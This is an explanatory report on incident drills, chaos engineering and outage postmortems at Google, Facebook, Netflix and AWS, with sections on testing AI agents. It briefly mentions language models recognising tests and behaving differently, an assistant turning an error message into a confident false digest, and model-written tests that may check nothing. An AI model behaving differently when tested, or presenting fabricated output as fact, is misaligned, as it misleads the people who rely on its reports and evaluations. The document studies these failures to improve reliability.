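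In a simulated power cut, a data center had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators without help from headquarters. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. In both this case and the conference call, the plan would have passed an inspection of the paperwork.

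### Designing a drill

The scenario should go beyond what a team can test on an ordinary day. Krishnan recommends that teams practice routine failures, such as switching one service to its backup, year-round and use the annual event to test connections between teams that rarely work together. Experts from several departments design the larger scenarios because no single team knows all the dependencies. Google has powered down data centers, corrupted stored data on purpose and made a whole team unreachable for 72 hours.

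Staff learn three or four months ahead that a drill will take place in a certain week or month. It runs around the clock for three or four days and involves hundreds of engineers. One group responds to the failures while another watches their messages and keeps the exercise under control. The organizers exclude some leaders and experts. They also want to see how people cope with exhaustion, which shows by about the third day.

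DiRT's drills on live systems have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Engineers from several teams therefore review each test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. A new test may run first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but the results are less realistic if the copy is configured differently from the real system. If a team already knows that its service would not survive a test, the organizers exempt the service and count it as having failed. Experts in a command center follow every test and step in if one goes wrong.

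The organizers also need stop conditions, which are signs that they should end the drill. Writing these down beforehand is safer, because people who have spent months preparing a drill may be slow to abandon it. For example, they might stop if more than 1% of orders fail for five minutes, or if a real incident begins. Stopping can also cause trouble. One Google drill shut down the building that housed the paging system, so thousands of alerts piled up. When the organizers reversed the shutdown, engineers received all the alerts at once and could not tell the real ones from those from the drill.

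For the debrief, Google asks participants to file a bug report for everything that broke, including procedures. The organizers then spend a couple of weeks sorting about a thousand issues. Krishnan says they can get 80 to 85 percent of them closed with little effort. That is more detail than Google or Etsy gives about the repairs that follow postmortems, but she doesn't say how long closing the issues takes or how serious the remaining ones are. She also found that departments where earlier outages had led to a search for someone to blame were more reluctant to take part.

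### Drills in the nuclear Navy and aviation

A former submarine engineer interviewed by Google said that US nuclear Navy crews held live drills two or three days a week, or more than a hundred days a year. Crews also talked through hypothetical failures, but the Navy did not consider this sufficient, because people forget a response they have not practiced.

An annual drill can find a faulty plan, but it gives each person little practice. If 24 engineers share the on-call work and three respond to each drill, even quarterly drills give each engineer only one turn every two years. Google's teams get some of the missing practice from the tests they run during the year.

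The aviation industry cannot break live equipment without endangering passengers. An engineer who had worked on air traffic control told Google that the industry uses detailed replicas of control rooms, fed with live data. Most web services can take the Navy's approach, but a company that wants to practice recovering from a permanent loss of data should use a replica.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

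Facebook is a good test of whether drills prepare a company, because it had run them for years before one of its worst outages. When its drill program began, Facebook had only three major data centers and was not prepared to lose one (Meta, 2023). It later added enough capacity to survive the loss of any single region. Its early drills moved traffic away from a data center but left the servers switched on (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

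Facebook's engineers call this "draining" a data center. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the software they built to do it. They ran several drain tests a week and a harsher "storm" drill every quarter, which also stopped data replication and cut the data center off from the network. The first drain tests covered only web servers and took more than ten hours. By 2018, the engineers could drain all user-facing traffic from any data center in under 40 minutes. They improved the software over the same years that they practiced with it, so it is hard to say how much the practice alone contributed.

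If a service's health measurements were outside the permitted range during a test, the software paused the drain until an operator intervened. This happened once in several dozen tests. In one test, engineers restored web traffic before restoring a service it relied on, and errors continued for more than five hours. They then added the missing dependency to their instructions. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that drain tests revealed such dependencies more reliably than log analysis did.

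Facebook had also used the software in more than 100 real incidents. In one, a faulty setting crashed a search service throughout a data center. Engineers detected the problem in two minutes and drained the service's traffic in another seven, but took 20 minutes after detection to find the cause. Users therefore had working search after about nine minutes, instead of the 22 or more it would have taken if engineers had waited for the diagnosis.

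On October 4, 2021, someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins Facebook's data centers. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected all of the data centers, and a bug kept an audit tool from blocking it. Facebook's address servers, which browsers use to find its sites, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centers, so they all withdrew. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, Facebook declined to add to its account, so outsiders cannot tell whether a drill would have found the bug.

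Engineers lost their normal and backup access to the data centers, along with many of the tools they used to investigate outages. They had to send people to the buildings, where strong security slowed them down. By the time the backbone was working again, power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits its storm drills with giving engineers the experience to bring services back gradually, and there were no further systemwide failures. It also acknowledges that it had never run a drill that took down the whole backbone.

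The drills seem to have helped with the restart, although that is Facebook's own judgment from the day after the outage. They helped much less in the earlier hours, when engineers could not reach their equipment. The 2018 paper explicitly assumed that a disaster affects only part of the infrastructure. This is reasonable for hurricanes, and draining traffic depends on it, because a working data center has to receive the traffic. Drills prepare people for the parts of a real disaster that resemble something they have rehearsed. A company can find its next scenario by asking what has kept working in every drill so far, as the backbone had at Facebook.

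Meta's newer drills are much harsher. *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting the power to whole production regions without preparing them first. Engineers started with regions that were not yet in service and with test copies, then moved to small live regions and finally to large ones. They decided beforehand that brief errors were acceptable but that lost data, permanent damage to buildings and lasting effects outside the region were not. The software that starts every other service in a region could depend on a service it had not yet started, so Meta built a separate recovery kit to break such circular dependencies.

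A real incident suggests that this kind of preparation is useful. According to @Scale (2026), a publication of Meta's engineering conferences, a change disabled the software that starts services in one data center, and engineers needed that software to undo the change. They redirected users' traffic elsewhere, so most users had only a short outage, and restarted the software with tools that did not depend on it. This incident again involved the loss of only one site, and Meta's account of the power cuts does not mention rehearsing the loss of the backbone.

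### What drills reveal about agents

People remember some of a drill, but an AI agent learns from one only if the results are added to its instructions, memory file or training. The drill still exposes faults in the systems and procedures around the agent. In Google's earthquake drill, an agent would also have been unable to redirect the alerts, and would have waited for the same absent approvers if it needed approval. A drill could also show what an agent does when it can't follow the official procedure. An agent that pays with any credit card it can find is a security problem, unlike an employee who generously offers his own.

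Agents can be tested more often than people. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google engineers test their agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a program counts the proposed repair as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, including the software and version. This test is much stricter than Drammeh's word-matching. But it covers only incidents that have already happened, and the best reference answers come from human experts. As agents handle more of the incidents, fewer engineers will have the first-hand knowledge to check those answers.

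tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents* (2026) argues that replaying old failures is not enough, because an agent rarely fails the same way twice. It proposes that companies deliberately degrade their agent systems and have the usual on-call staff respond. That would give the people practice and test the alarms. It would say less about the agents if they recognized the exercise as a test, since language models can sometimes do this and may then behave differently. Google labels the pages it sends during a drill so that nobody puts an exercise ahead of a real fault. For agents, it would be better to give the label only to the people supervising them.

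### Drills without the agents

For a company that depends on agents, the most important thing to practice is working without them. Suppose the food delivery company now has agents that respond first to its alerts. Tom plans a two-hour drill for a quiet week and tells the engineers which week but not which day. He slows down the address-lookup service for a small share of customers and lets the agents begin to investigate. Ten minutes later he revokes the agents' access. He also turns off the engineers' own AI assistants, because a failure at the model's supplier could disable both.

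Priya now has to find out what the agents have already changed, get into the affected systems and finish the repair. If the exercise reaches a stop condition, Tom will remove the fault and restore the agents with one command. Afterwards the team lists everything that only an agent knew or had permission to do. They might discover that Priya's access expired months ago, or that the only current instructions are in a file written for the agents. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021, when the tools they needed for the repair depended on the failed network.

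Papapanagiotou and colleagues would probably object to spending much time on this. They call preserving manual skills artificially "counterproductive" and want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. This makes sense for repairs that agents do reliably and that people could no longer do quickly enough by hand. But on Google's own scale of autonomy, people still handle unfamiliar incidents at every level except the highest, and they need practice for those. Veeraraghavan and colleagues originally hoped to take people out of disaster response too, but gave up because operators' judgment was too hard to encode. Language models may have made that easier since 2018, but people still have to take over if the model's supplier has an outage.

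Nobody appears to have published an account of running a drill like Tom's, though some companies may run them privately. A first attempt would take little effort, because the company could announce it in advance and limit it to one service for an hour. Engineers would mostly find missing permissions and outdated instructions. Keeping people able to do the repairs would take much more effort, since every engineer on the rota would need regular turns.

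## Chaos engineering at Netflix

Game days take months to prepare and mainly exercise people. Netflix changes its live software hundreds of times a day, so the results of a yearly drill would soon be out of date. Its engineers also wanted to know whether the software could survive a failure without anyone's help. They developed chaos engineering, the practice of running controlled experiments that inject faults into a system, usually while customers are using it, to test a stated hypothesis about how it will behave.

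### From single servers to whole regions

Netflix runs the software behind its menus, searches and recommendations on thousands of servers rented from Amazon, any of which can fail. Chaos Monkey, which Netflix released to the public in 2012, shuts down some of these servers at random, but only during office hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) explain in *Chaos Engineering* that it was meant to encourage engineers to write services that keep working when a server disappears. Random shutdowns give engineers a more pressing reason to do this than a written guideline does, and Basiri and colleagues report that all Netflix engineers came to design for them routinely.

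Netflix then began simulating larger failures. Amazon groups its data centers into regions, and Netflix used three, in Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. In monthly exercises named Chaos Kong, engineers acted as though one region had failed and sent its traffic to the other two. They couldn't switch off an Amazon region, so the exercise tested how well they could redirect traffic but not the other effects of a real failure. In a real failure, they might also lose some of the tools they need to redirect traffic, just as Facebook's engineers lost tools they needed during its 2021 outage.

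A third program, Failure Injection Testing, worked on a much smaller scale. It could make requests between Netflix services fail or slow down, and it could limit these faults to selected users. Netflix could then compare users who experienced a fault with users who did not.

### The experimental method

An experiment starts with a measure of the system's normal behavior, which Basiri and colleagues call its steady state. Netflix uses the number of people who start streaming a video each second. This number follows much the same curve every day, so engineers can tell when something is wrong. An online shop might count completed purchases. Engineers also watch internal measures such as processor load, and may end an experiment early because of them. But its hypothesis concerns what users experience, since a service can slow down considerably before a viewer notices.

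The engineers hypothesize that the steady state will be about the same in a group that experiences a fault and a group that does not, and then try to disprove this. They choose a realistic fault, such as a dead server, a slow network or a sudden surge of requests. Past outages are a good source of ideas.

Basiri and colleagues recommend running experiments on the live system because a test copy never matches it completely. They had seen failures in which a cache in front of a service stored a temporary error as if it were an answer and kept returning it to other services. Tests of the service or the cache alone would probably have missed this. They also want experiments to run automatically and repeatedly, because a result becomes less reliable each time someone changes the software.

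Deliberately breaking a live system can harm customers, so engineers limit the blast radius, which is how much of the system or how many users the fault can affect.

### A ChAP experiment step by step

By 2016 Netflix was building the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to run such experiments. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak et al., 2017) describes an early version, in which an engineer had to judge the result from graphs. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein et al., 2019) explains how a later version worked, using the example of the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch, but they will lose their place.

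1. An engineer tells ChAP to fail all calls to bookmarks from the API service, which handles requests from viewers' devices.
2. ChAP creates two small copies of the API service. If the original has 180 servers and each group is to contain 1% of users, each copy gets two servers.
3. The program that receives all incoming requests assigns 1% of users at random to a control group and another 1% to the experiment. It sends each group to its own copy and labels the experimental group's requests so that their calls to bookmarks fail. Bookmarks itself keeps running for everyone else.
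4. ChAP receives counts of successful and failed video starts for both groups every second. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, which is too slow for stopping a harmful experiment.
5. If the experimental group does much worse, ChAP stops the experiment. Otherwise it runs for the planned time, after which ChAP removes the copies and another program tests whether the groups differed by more than chance.

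Because the control group also uses a newly built copy, the copying itself cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Basiri and colleagues report a result for another experiment, though not for bookmarks. In that experiment, ChAP delayed calls to a service by about 900 milliseconds. Each waiting call occupied a thread, a slot in which a program can do one piece of work. Netflix's usual pool has ten threads, which can handle 200 calls a second if each takes 50 milliseconds but only 11 if each takes 900. The pool filled up, so the software rejected further calls and used its fallback, a simpler default response. Slow calls held their threads for too long because the time limit on calls was much longer than nearly all of them normally took, so the engineers shortened it.

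ChAP runs only on weekdays from 9 to 5. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and none may run while Netflix is evacuating a region. These limits make some problems hard to detect. If 0.5% of viewers own a certain brand of television and none of them can start a video, total starts fall by only about 0.5%. Error counts, which might seem more sensitive, are noisy because a single faulty device that keeps retrying can produce many errors. The engineers therefore had to raise the error threshold for the automatic stop substantially.

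Few teams at Netflix used ChAP regularly, since running an experiment on live traffic is complicated. The platform's engineers therefore wrote a second program, Monocle, to design experiments automatically. It ranks the calls that each service makes to others:

- Criticality = type of call × share of traffic × (1 + retries) × number of linked calls

The first two factors are weights. A call with the usual wrapper for fallbacks has a weight of 100, and if at least a tenth of requests trigger it, its traffic weight is 1,000. With one retry and two linked calls, its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 400,000. Monocle multiplies this by 3 for an experiment that makes the call fail outright, and by a smaller number for one that only delays it. It gives a negative score to any experiment it classifies as unsafe, such as failing a call that has no fallback, and runs only experiments with positive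 scores. This is sensible, because engineers can see without an experiment that a missing fallback is a risk, though they still have to add the fallback.

### Game days and safety science

A game day requires people to respond, but a successful ChAP experiment doesn't, because the software handles the failure and viewers keep watching. ChAP can therefore run far more often, but it gives on-call staff no practice. Chaos Kong falls between a game day and ChAP.

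Netflix's three papers explain the method in terms of software testing and experimental design. Members of a "Resilience Engineering team" wrote the 2019 paper, but it cites only works on software. Lorin Hochstein, who co-wrote all three papers, made the connection to safety science in his own essays, including one from 2021. Even so, chaos engineering mostly tests fallbacks prepared in advance, which Allspaw would call redundancy rather than resilience.

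### Evidence for the benefits

Most of the evidence that chaos engineering prevents outages is testimony. Netflix calls Chaos Monkey a success and reports that Monocle's experiments found several wrong timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. The papers do not report how many experiments found nothing or whether outages became rarer. Monocle also helped without experiments, by displaying the settings of different services together so that engineers could see that some timeouts contradicted one another.

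There is better evidence that chaos experiments test the right code. Both of the earlier Netflix papers cite a 2014 study by Ding Yuan and colleagues, who traced 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed data systems to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Bugs in error-handling code can survive for a long time because the code rarely runs in normal operation, but chaos experiments make it run.

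*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how teams use chaos engineering and how well it works, found that writers on the subject focus on defining a steady state, forming a hypothesis and choosing realistic events. Fewer discuss running experiments in production, which surprised the reviewers because it is one of the method's main principles. If many teams experiment only on test systems, Netflix's experience is a poor basis for predicting how much they will benefit.

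A company with an automated platform for chaos experiments could measure their benefit fairly well by running them on a random half of its services and comparing the two halves' outages over the next year or two. It would need a lot of outages to see a difference, which may be why such comparisons are hard to find.

### Faults that nobody imagined

Engineers can inject only faults that somebody has thought of and that their tools can produce. In one ChAP experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of Netflix handled them well. But in a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this, because the tool could produce only one kind of error at each point.

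Defenders can reply that engineers need to foresee only a fault's effect, not its cause. A full disk, a bad release and a shortage of memory all reach the calling service as an error or a delay. The thread-pool experiment also shows that a simple, foreseeable fault can have a consequence nobody expected. These points answer much of the objection, although the missing directory entries were neither an error nor a delay.

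Combinations of faults, which Cook and Perrow both blame for disasters, are a bigger problem. A service that depends on 100 others has 100 possible single failures, but 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test only a few of these combinations. ChAP does not run during an evacuation, which protects viewers but also prevents Netflix from testing how it would cope with a second failure at that moment.

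### Common faults in agent software

To apply this method to AI agents, engineers first need to know how agents fail. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 385 from 13,602 bug reports and repairs in 40 open-source projects and found 34 types of fault. The two most common root causes were data in a format that the receiving program did not expect (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project relied on (21.9%). Both problems also occur in ordinary software, but agents make the first more likely because a model does not always produce the same format.

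Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners about the list, and 83.8% said it covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding coordination problems between agents. The researchers had excluded reports that developers could not reproduce. This probably removed some of the faults most characteristic of agents, since an agent can fail once and then succeed on the same task.

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a framework that would simulate failed agents, delayed messages and spreading failures in groups of agents. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028, and the project's first result was a review of the literature on chaos engineering. Owotogbe would isolate the failures in a sandbox to limit the risk, which is prudent but gives up some of the realism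 that Netflix values.

### One faulty agent in a team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in a team faulty and measured how much worse the team performed. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging which of two texts was better, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models. To create the faults, they either had a language model rewrite the agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes that were hard to notice, or used a program to intercept the agent's messages and insert errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences.

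Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work along a line, 10.5% in teams whose members all talked to one another, and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues give the hierarchical losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference. They think hierarchy helped because the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer and could reject a bad one.

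This seems to support having an incident commander, but there were only two systems of each kind, and they differed in other ways. The benefit may have come from having several agents work on the same problem, which a team could do without a hierarchy. Both hierarchical systems also did all four tasks, while one linear system and one flat system did only programming, the task where faults did the most damage.

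In the main experiments, the faulty agent was also never in charge. Huang and colleagues tried faulty instructors in one linear and one flat system, and both did worse on programming than with a faulty worker. The linear system scored 22.0 instead of 26.8, and the flat one 25.3 instead of 29.3. They did not test a faulty orchestrator in a hierarchical team.

Some teams improved when the researchers inserted errors. In one case, a second agent noticed the inserted error and asked for a correction, and the first agent also fixed a mistake that was already there. But when a faulty line of code came with a comment that the bug had been corrected, the other agents accepted it.

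Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the more vulnerable systems. They told every agent to challenge the others' work, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In one linear system, rewritten instructions had reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two remedies together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This is impressive, but the faults affected only one agent's instructions or messages, not the model that all the agents shared.

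### Slow messages and failed tools

Chaos experiments depend on a steady state, but AI agents do not behave very consistently. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed a single step by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying one call to the model added an average of 48.1 seconds to the total time (median 13.9), and delaying one message between agents added an average of 59.2 seconds (median 6.6).

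Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small delay can spread through a long conversation. The gap between the averages and the medians suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the increase, and agents sometimes have long runs even without a fault. The results do not show how much fault-free runs differed from one another. Comparing two sets of them would show how much of the increase was chance. In a simple two-agent system, the same delays added only 1.05 and 1.30 seconds.

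*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested single agents, also on older models, in 1,280 runs of tasks such as booking flights. Rewording the tasks lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. In a separate set of runs, Gupta made about a sixth of the tool calls fail. Agents succeeded 98.75% of the time when calls timed out and 93.75% when the service returned rate-limit errors. Each kind of fault had 80 runs, so these rates mean 79 and 75 successes. A mixture of faults gave 77, so the finding that rate-limit errors do more harm than the mixture depends on two runs. Gupta also claims that tests with a single attempt overstate reliability by 20 to 40 percent, but the published tables do not show this.

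More tools are becoming available. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, which injects faults by altering the model's responses. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records of runs from five multi-agent systems, covering ten types of fault, for testing whether monitoring software can identify and locate the faults. These tools make it easier to repeat an experiment enough times to separate a fault's effect from ordinary variation.

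### Language models that run the experiments

*ChaosEater* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) presents a system in which language models do the engineers' work. It is built for systems that run on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines according to configuration files. The models read the files, choose a steady state and write a test for it. They then choose a fault and plan the experiment, which existing tools carry out. If a test fails, the models change the configuration and repeat the experiment until every test passes.

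Kikuta and colleagues tried ChaosEater five times each on a small web server and a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files. They had deliberately set up the web server so that it would not restart after a crash, and the shop with only one copy of the program that displays its pages. ChaosEater corrected the web server in all five runs and the shop in four. A run on the web server took 11 minutes and cost about $0.21, while a run on the shop took 25 minutes and cost $0.84. An engineer would have cost much more, but both weaknesses were well-known types that an experienced engineer might have spotted by reading the files.

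The models both write the tests and change the system until it passes them, so a poor test could leave a weakness undetected. ChaosEater first runs each test on the healthy system to confirm that it passes, but a test that checks nothing would pass both before and after the fault.

### Silent failures in a working agent system

Tests that check nothing do occur in practice. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that had run on one Mac since March 2026. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, used models from eight providers and sent its owner messages such as a daily digest of research. By the end of the study, 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks protected it. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu sorted them by how the failure had escaped notice:

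| Type | What happened | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Correct code behaved differently on the live machine | 1 |
| Wrong assumption | Code expected a file location or format that the live system did not have | 4 |
| Lost error | A program discarded the error or removed its cause | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turned bad input into plausible but false output | 4 |
| Omission or blind spot | Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the fault | 8 |

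Wu calls the fabrications "fail-plausible". In the clearest case, a nightly job asked a model to summarize about 290 notes, then, in a second request, to find themes in the summaries. An invalid character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. The job's logging code printed its messages to the same channel as its results, so the job stored the error as a summary. In response to the second request, the model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the owner received it as a routine digest.

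No single component broke down. The model continued the text coherently, as it usually does. The text wasn't labeled as an error message, and trouble at a technology platform is a likely topic for text full of error codes. Sending the log messages to a separate channel would have prevented the sequence, and Wu made that change.

Such failures are a serious problem for chaos engineering. Netflix can rely on counting video starts because a viewer either sees the film or does not. A company that counted digests delivered on time would have counted the false digest as a success. For agents, the steady-state measure has to include whether the content is true.

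Failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, the Mac's security settings had blocked a backup. The same settings blocked several of the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned empty results, which Wu's records listed as normal.

### Deliberate sabotage

The program that ran Wu's checks read each check's code from a particular field in a file. In 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty instruction, which always succeeds, and reported a pass every time. Wu writes that this went on for months, but given the system's age, it can have been at most about three months.

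Wu discovered the fault through what the study calls sabotage validation. Whenever Wu adds a check, someone creates the problem it should detect, confirms that it raises an alarm, and then undoes the damage. One new check raised no alarm, and the search for the reason led to the other empty checks. Chaos engineers inject a fault to see whether a system survives, whereas sabotage validation tests whether anyone would find out if the system failed.

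A company could test agents that investigate outages in the same way. On a test system, Tom at the food delivery company could replace a log file with an error page and ask an agent why orders are failing. A good agent would report that it could not read the log. If it invented a cause, Tom would also learn whether the reviewer or the monitoring system detected the error.

Sabotage, like ChAP, tests only for problems that somebody has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. Twelve involved a kind of problem that no check covered. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13, so they were useful mainly against known failures.

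These figures come from one system with one owner. Claude helped build the system, write the postmortems and classify the incidents, and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent person checked the classification, though the postmortems are public. The count excludes failures that nobody has noticed. About 70% of the failures were found because a person read the output and thought something looked wrong, so Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed.

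## The AWS outage of October 2025 and the limits of automated operations

Most of the failures in Wu's assistant were found because somebody read its messages. Nobody can check the automated systems that way at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and software to other companies. Its database service, DynamoDB, has hundreds of thousands of network address records in each region, which programs keep up to date. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, those programs erased DynamoDB's main addresses in Northern Virginia and could not restore them. InfoQ (2025) describes the region as AWS's most popular. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* lists Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop among the thousands of sites and apps that crashed or ran poorly.

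### How the addresses disappeared

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and receives the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. The DNS records have to change often because AWS adds load balancers to increase capacity and removes them when hardware fails.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two kinds of program manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones each DynamoDB endpoint (a name programs use to reach the service) should use. The DNS Enactor applies the plan to one endpoint after another. AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centers, so that updates continue if one fails.

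An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It normally finishes so quickly that one check is enough. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. With invented plan numbers, and with the letters A and B for the Enactors, the sequence was as follows:

1. Enactor A checks plan 100, finds that it is newer than the plan in force, and begins to apply it. It has to retry several endpoints and falls far behind.
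2. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches 150. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. B starts a cleanup that deletes plans much older than its own. At the same moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. A made its check long ago, so nothing stops it.
4. B's cleanup deletes plan 100 because of its age. The main endpoint is now using plan 100, so all its addresses disappear.
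5. With the active plan missing, the system is in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply another plan.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the programs act. Retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are each sensible on their own. AWS had three Enactors to make updates more reliable, but the race could not have happened with only one. This is a clear example of Perrow's warning that safety devices add parts that can interact. In Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein likewise notes that technology that improves reliability hurt AWS in this case.

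The talk he discusses, by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, differs slightly from the written summary. According to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Howard described a race between three Enactors rather than two, and attributed it to long delays in acquiring the locks that keep Enactors from updating the same endpoint at the same time. This partly answers a question raised in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* about why one Enactor was so slow. AWS's written summary does not address another question from that article, whether such a race had happened before.

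### From a missing record to a fourteen-hour outage

| Pacific time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB begin to fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the failure to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work for EC2 and begin selective restarts |
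| 5:28 a.m. | Some new EC2 servers start successfully |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally again |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch failover back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers repaired the original fault by hand in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but most of the outage came after the repair. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, has a program that manages the physical machines they run on. The program holds a temporary lease on each machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. The fault stopped these renewals, and as the leases ran out, EC2 had fewer and fewer machines on which to start new virtual servers. Servers that customers were already using kept running.

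When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the program's host machines, which emptied the queues.

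By then, a second backlog had built up in the system that sends network settings to new servers, so some servers started without a working connection. The load balancers' health checks tested these servers too early and failed, even where the equipment was sound. The health-check system removed equipment from service, restored it when the next check passed, and then removed it again. This extra work slowed the health checks further and triggered automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the failover. Facebook had similar trouble in 2021, when a rule meant to protect users took its address servers off the internet.

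A smaller failure at AWS's customer support site resembles the silent failures that Wu recorded. The site switched to another region as planned. Engineers had designed the site to bypass a system that holds account data if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against applying wrong plans. This was prudent because any region running the same code could have failed in the same way. AWS did not explain in its summary how it kept the records current in the meantime.

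### What each practice could have caught

An error budget would have given no warning, because the race condition had not yet made any requests fail. If nobody could connect for 157 minutes, a service with a 99.99% availability objective would have used up about three years of its error budget. Some existing connections may have kept working, so the true figure is probably lower. A burn-rate alert would have gone off within about a minute, and AWS says its engineers started work immediately. Freezing releases would not have helped either, since AWS does not mention a release as the trigger.

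Chaos engineers could have found the race condition by slowing down an Enactor, but the 900-millisecond delay used in Netflix's experiment would probably have been too short. The Enactor had to fall many plans behind and then write its old plan just as another Enactor was cleaning up. Anyone who thought to test this sequence would already have understood the flaw, but a program that tried thousands of random delays on a copy of the system might have found it by chance.

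A game day would have had a better chance of exposing the trouble in EC2. Engineers could have cut the lease program off from DynamoDB and then reconnected it. The drill would have had to be long, though, because the leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. Most of them might still have been valid after ten minutes, so a short drill could have falsely reassured the engineers.

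Incident command might have shortened the outage. Engineers switched off the failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after the health-check failures were first detected. Turning off a safety mechanism during an outage is a decision that needs one owner. But AWS does not say who made it or what the engineers tried first, so outsiders can't tell whether the response lacked a commander.

The value of earlier postmortems depends on whether an Enactor had ever fallen far behind without doing damage. Etsy would have reviewed such an event if it surprised people, but Google's usual triggers might not have prompted a review because no user would have noticed. Other services had depended on DynamoDB for years. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that spread to other services in the US-East region in the same way.

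### The VOID's study of automation in incidents

The VOID, an open database, collects public incident reports from many companies. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) searched more than 10,000 of them for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, of which 189 remained after the first round of coding. The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution, and whether people had stepped in.

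People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents. Automation often had several roles in the same incident, and sometimes it unexpectedly made the incident worse. The AWS outage would fit most of the codes for these roles, since automation caused it, detected part of it and hindered recovery.

Public incident reports can leave out faults that automation resolves alone, so human intervention in three out of four reported incidents does not mean that automation needs help that often. Suppose a company's software deals with 1,000 faults in a month. It resolves 980 of them alone, and nobody writes those up. The other 20 cause outages that customers notice, and an engineer has to step in for 15 of these. A study of the company's public reports would find human intervention in 75% of incidents, although people were needed for only 1.5% of the faults.

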